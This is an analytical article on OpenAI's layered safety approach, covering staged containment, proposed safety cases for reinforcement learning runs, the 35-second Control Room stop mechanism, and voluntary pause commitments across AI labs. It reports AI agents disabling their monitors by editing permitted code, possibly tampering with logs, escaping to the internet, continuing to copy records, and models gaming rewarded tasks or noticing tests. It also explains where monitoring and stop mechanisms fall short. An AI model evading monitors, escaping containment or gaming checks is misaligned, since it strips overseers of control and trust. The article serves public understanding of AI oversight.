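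The weight on each layer changes as a model moves towards release.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Layers that carry most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | No live internet during training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees, for practical work | The internet, Slack, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, blocking classifiers and monitoring |
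| External release | People and organisations generally | A much wider range of tasks and systems | Alignment, blocking classifiers and investigation after the event |

OpenAI relies on containment during research because it can't yet count on alignment to prevent harm. A model at that stage hasn't finished the safety training and reviews that release requires. Researchers also run larger setups than customers do, including one with 10,000 agents working on a famous mathematics problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. Training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reads individually. OpenAI therefore places three barriers around the model: a sandbox that restricts its privileges, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out.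 If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically pages the security team and stops the work.

Much of that containment disappears when employees start using the model for practical work, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. Before allowing this, the company tests the model's alignment and monitorability, partly by rerunning records of past work in Codex. The October agents that disabled their monitors were already at this stage. Neither alignment training nor Auto-Review, two of the most important layers at this stage, stopped them.

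Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and automated attacks, and reviews alerts from internal use. It also brings in outside testers for its most capable models. After release, investigators look for misuse across accounts, and the company limits some advanced cybersecurity and life-science abilities to users it has vetted.

A model needs to pass a safety review before each move between stages. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a dangerous ability requires. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The November account says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions to move between stages, so it is unclear which ones the group will see.

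### What OpenAI proposed for reinforcement learning

Six weeks after pausing some training in August, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a training run should continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes requiring companies to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens when employees or customers use the model.

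The documentation would cover three kinds of safeguard. For alignment, developers would repair tasks that reward cheating, check training data both by hand and with AI agents, and keep automatic graders from reading the chain of thought. They would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and would set thresholds above which a run could not proceed.

To test containment, developers would use versions of the model saved during training to attack the sandbox and every service the model might reach, such as the package server that OpenAI's agents used in July. They would also store transcripts in a form that nobody can alter afterwards, which would have helped to settle whether those agents' tampering extended to the logs.

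For monitoring, they would use detectors with high recall and automatically pause a run if nobody answered a priority alert in time.

A second set of rules covers who reviews and approves the safety case. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team would write a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the case and independently estimates the risk. The training team would have to respond. The case would then go to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could veto the training run. The leader in charge of the run would be directly responsible for the safety case, and OpenAI would take that responsibility into account in performance reviews.

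The veto makes it easier to stop a run than a majority vote would. If three reviewers each recognised an unsafe run half the time, independently of one another, only one unsafe run in eight would get past all of them. But the reviewers work for the same company, face the same deadlines and read the same safety case. If they all made the same mistakes because they relied on the same misleading document, half of the unsafe runs would get through. The dissenting report is the most useful part of the proposal because it gives the reviewers a second document, written by someone with a reason to find faults.

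The guidelines also call for a plan to pause every affected run immediately if a new weakness undermines its safety case. A safety case can also fail without anyone finding a mistake in it. In its account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. The company intends to use the faults its auditor agents find as a core source of evidence for future safety cases.

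### Can a failed check stop the work?

A check protects people only if its result can change what happens next. In June 2026, an alert reached OpenAI's staff, who traced it to the right tests and let the tests continue. The claim "our monitors would detect this" in a safety case would have been correct, even though the alert did not stop the tests.

The response to the escape of 20 September was better, but slower than the first figures indicate. Although a person was reviewing the escape within twenty minutes, OpenAI did not stop the work until about two and a half hours later, according to 日本時事新聞. An agent taking one step every five seconds would take 1,800 steps in that time.

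OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop a job. Its *Control Room*, published on 9 November, describes a central system that tracks research work and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a researcher who starts a job gets an identification number for it. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system withdraws the authorisation, and the model produces nothing more for it. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier authorisations to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

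The control is built into the software that runs the models, rather than the code researchers write for each job. This is a sensible response to the October cases, in which agents removed monitoring by changing code and settings they had permission to edit. Control Room also blocks all requests if it fails, so an agent couldn't keep working by disabling it.

The hypothetical agent takes about seven steps in thirty-five seconds, but that time is counted only from when somebody decides to stop the job. On 20 September, Control Room would have shortened the shutdown but would not have helped the reviewer decide. An automatic rule, such as the one that now stops any research model found on the internet, removes the wait for a decision in cases simple enough to define in advance.

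CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the underlying research process may keep running after Control Room cuts off the model. A script the billing agent had already started could therefore keep copying records. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how often the alarm was false.

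### Promises to stop, and actual pauses

AI companies have usually written their conditions for stopping into safety frameworks, which list the safeguards required once a model's abilities pass set limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three included conditions for halting development and deployment if a company's safeguards were inadequate.

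OpenAI's version has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capabilities needs strong safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capabilities, which could create an entirely new route to severe harm, also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. It can still release a "Critical" model, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached that level for cybersecurity and was released with additional safeguards.

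Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses similar thresholds, called critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level. That version also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's September 2026 proposals would go further in one respect by requiring a safety document for every frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model's capability level.

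Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which relies on published Risk Reports. These reports set out the company's assessment of the dangers and give outsiders such as METR an argument to review. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the new policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

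Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its account of the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The obvious criticism is that the new policy releases Anthropic from its promise in a close race, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The company can disclose a danger to the public in a Risk Report without being obliged to do anything about it. Anthropic's argument has some force too, but any competitor could use it to justify carrying on.

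Voluntary pauses still happen in practice. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from doing research that could run code or reach the internet, then let jobs resume one by one as it assessed them. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, by IT之家's count. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman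 warns of AI takeover*.

These pauses were expensive, and they are evidence that OpenAI will stop. But the August and September pauses followed security failures, so they are less evidence that the company would stop because a safety case looked weak, before anything had gone wrong. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests is better evidence of that.

OpenAI complains that it paused without knowing whether its competitors apply comparable standards. Altman and Brockman therefore want shared rules requiring every company to prove its safeguards adequate before its models pass an agreed limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements that come from reasoning step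 by step. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and without enforcement a company could exempt itself when it fell behind.

### Who judges the safety case?

For now, AI companies mostly judge for themselves whether their combined checks are enough. At OpenAI, the team that wants the training run writes the safety case, and the leaders who approve it are responsible for the company's progress as well as its safety. This creates a conflict of interest, whatever the company's culture. California's lawsuit, as quoted by ITPro, alleges that OpenAI has a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", but no court has ruled on that allegation.

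The September guidelines would open safety cases to the board's committee and give auditors enough access to check them. But as 卜 describes the guidelines, the only thing they promise to publish is the results of investigations into serious misalignment. Anthropic's Risk Reports are more useful to the public in this respect, because readers can challenge the argument itself. Neither arrangement gives an outsider the power to refuse permission, which a nuclear regulator has.

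The evidence is also much weaker than in older industries. Aviation engineers design airliners so that a catastrophic failure of a system should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. They can't prove this by testing alone, since by the 3/n rule they would need three billion hours without a failure. They rely on long experience with similar designs and on parts whose ways of failing they understand. An AI company has neither for a new model, because the model's abilities may differ from any earlier model's and nobody can fully explain how it works.

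OpenAI concedes much of this. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability. An incomplete written argument is still better than an unwritten one, because a reviewer who disagrees can at least find the missing step.

But Raj reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent before Control Room will let the job run. That requirement was in force by 9 November, six weeks after OpenAI had described safety cases as something it was still working towards. So the company is approving cases that fall short of its own ideal. That may be reasonable for low-risk research, but OpenAI has not published the minimum that a case must meet.

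Monitorability would be a good place to start. OpenAI wants the first shared limit on more capable models to focus on it, but hasn't said how much further decline it would accept in its own models. If it published that figure, outsiders could use the next system card to check whether the company had kept to it.
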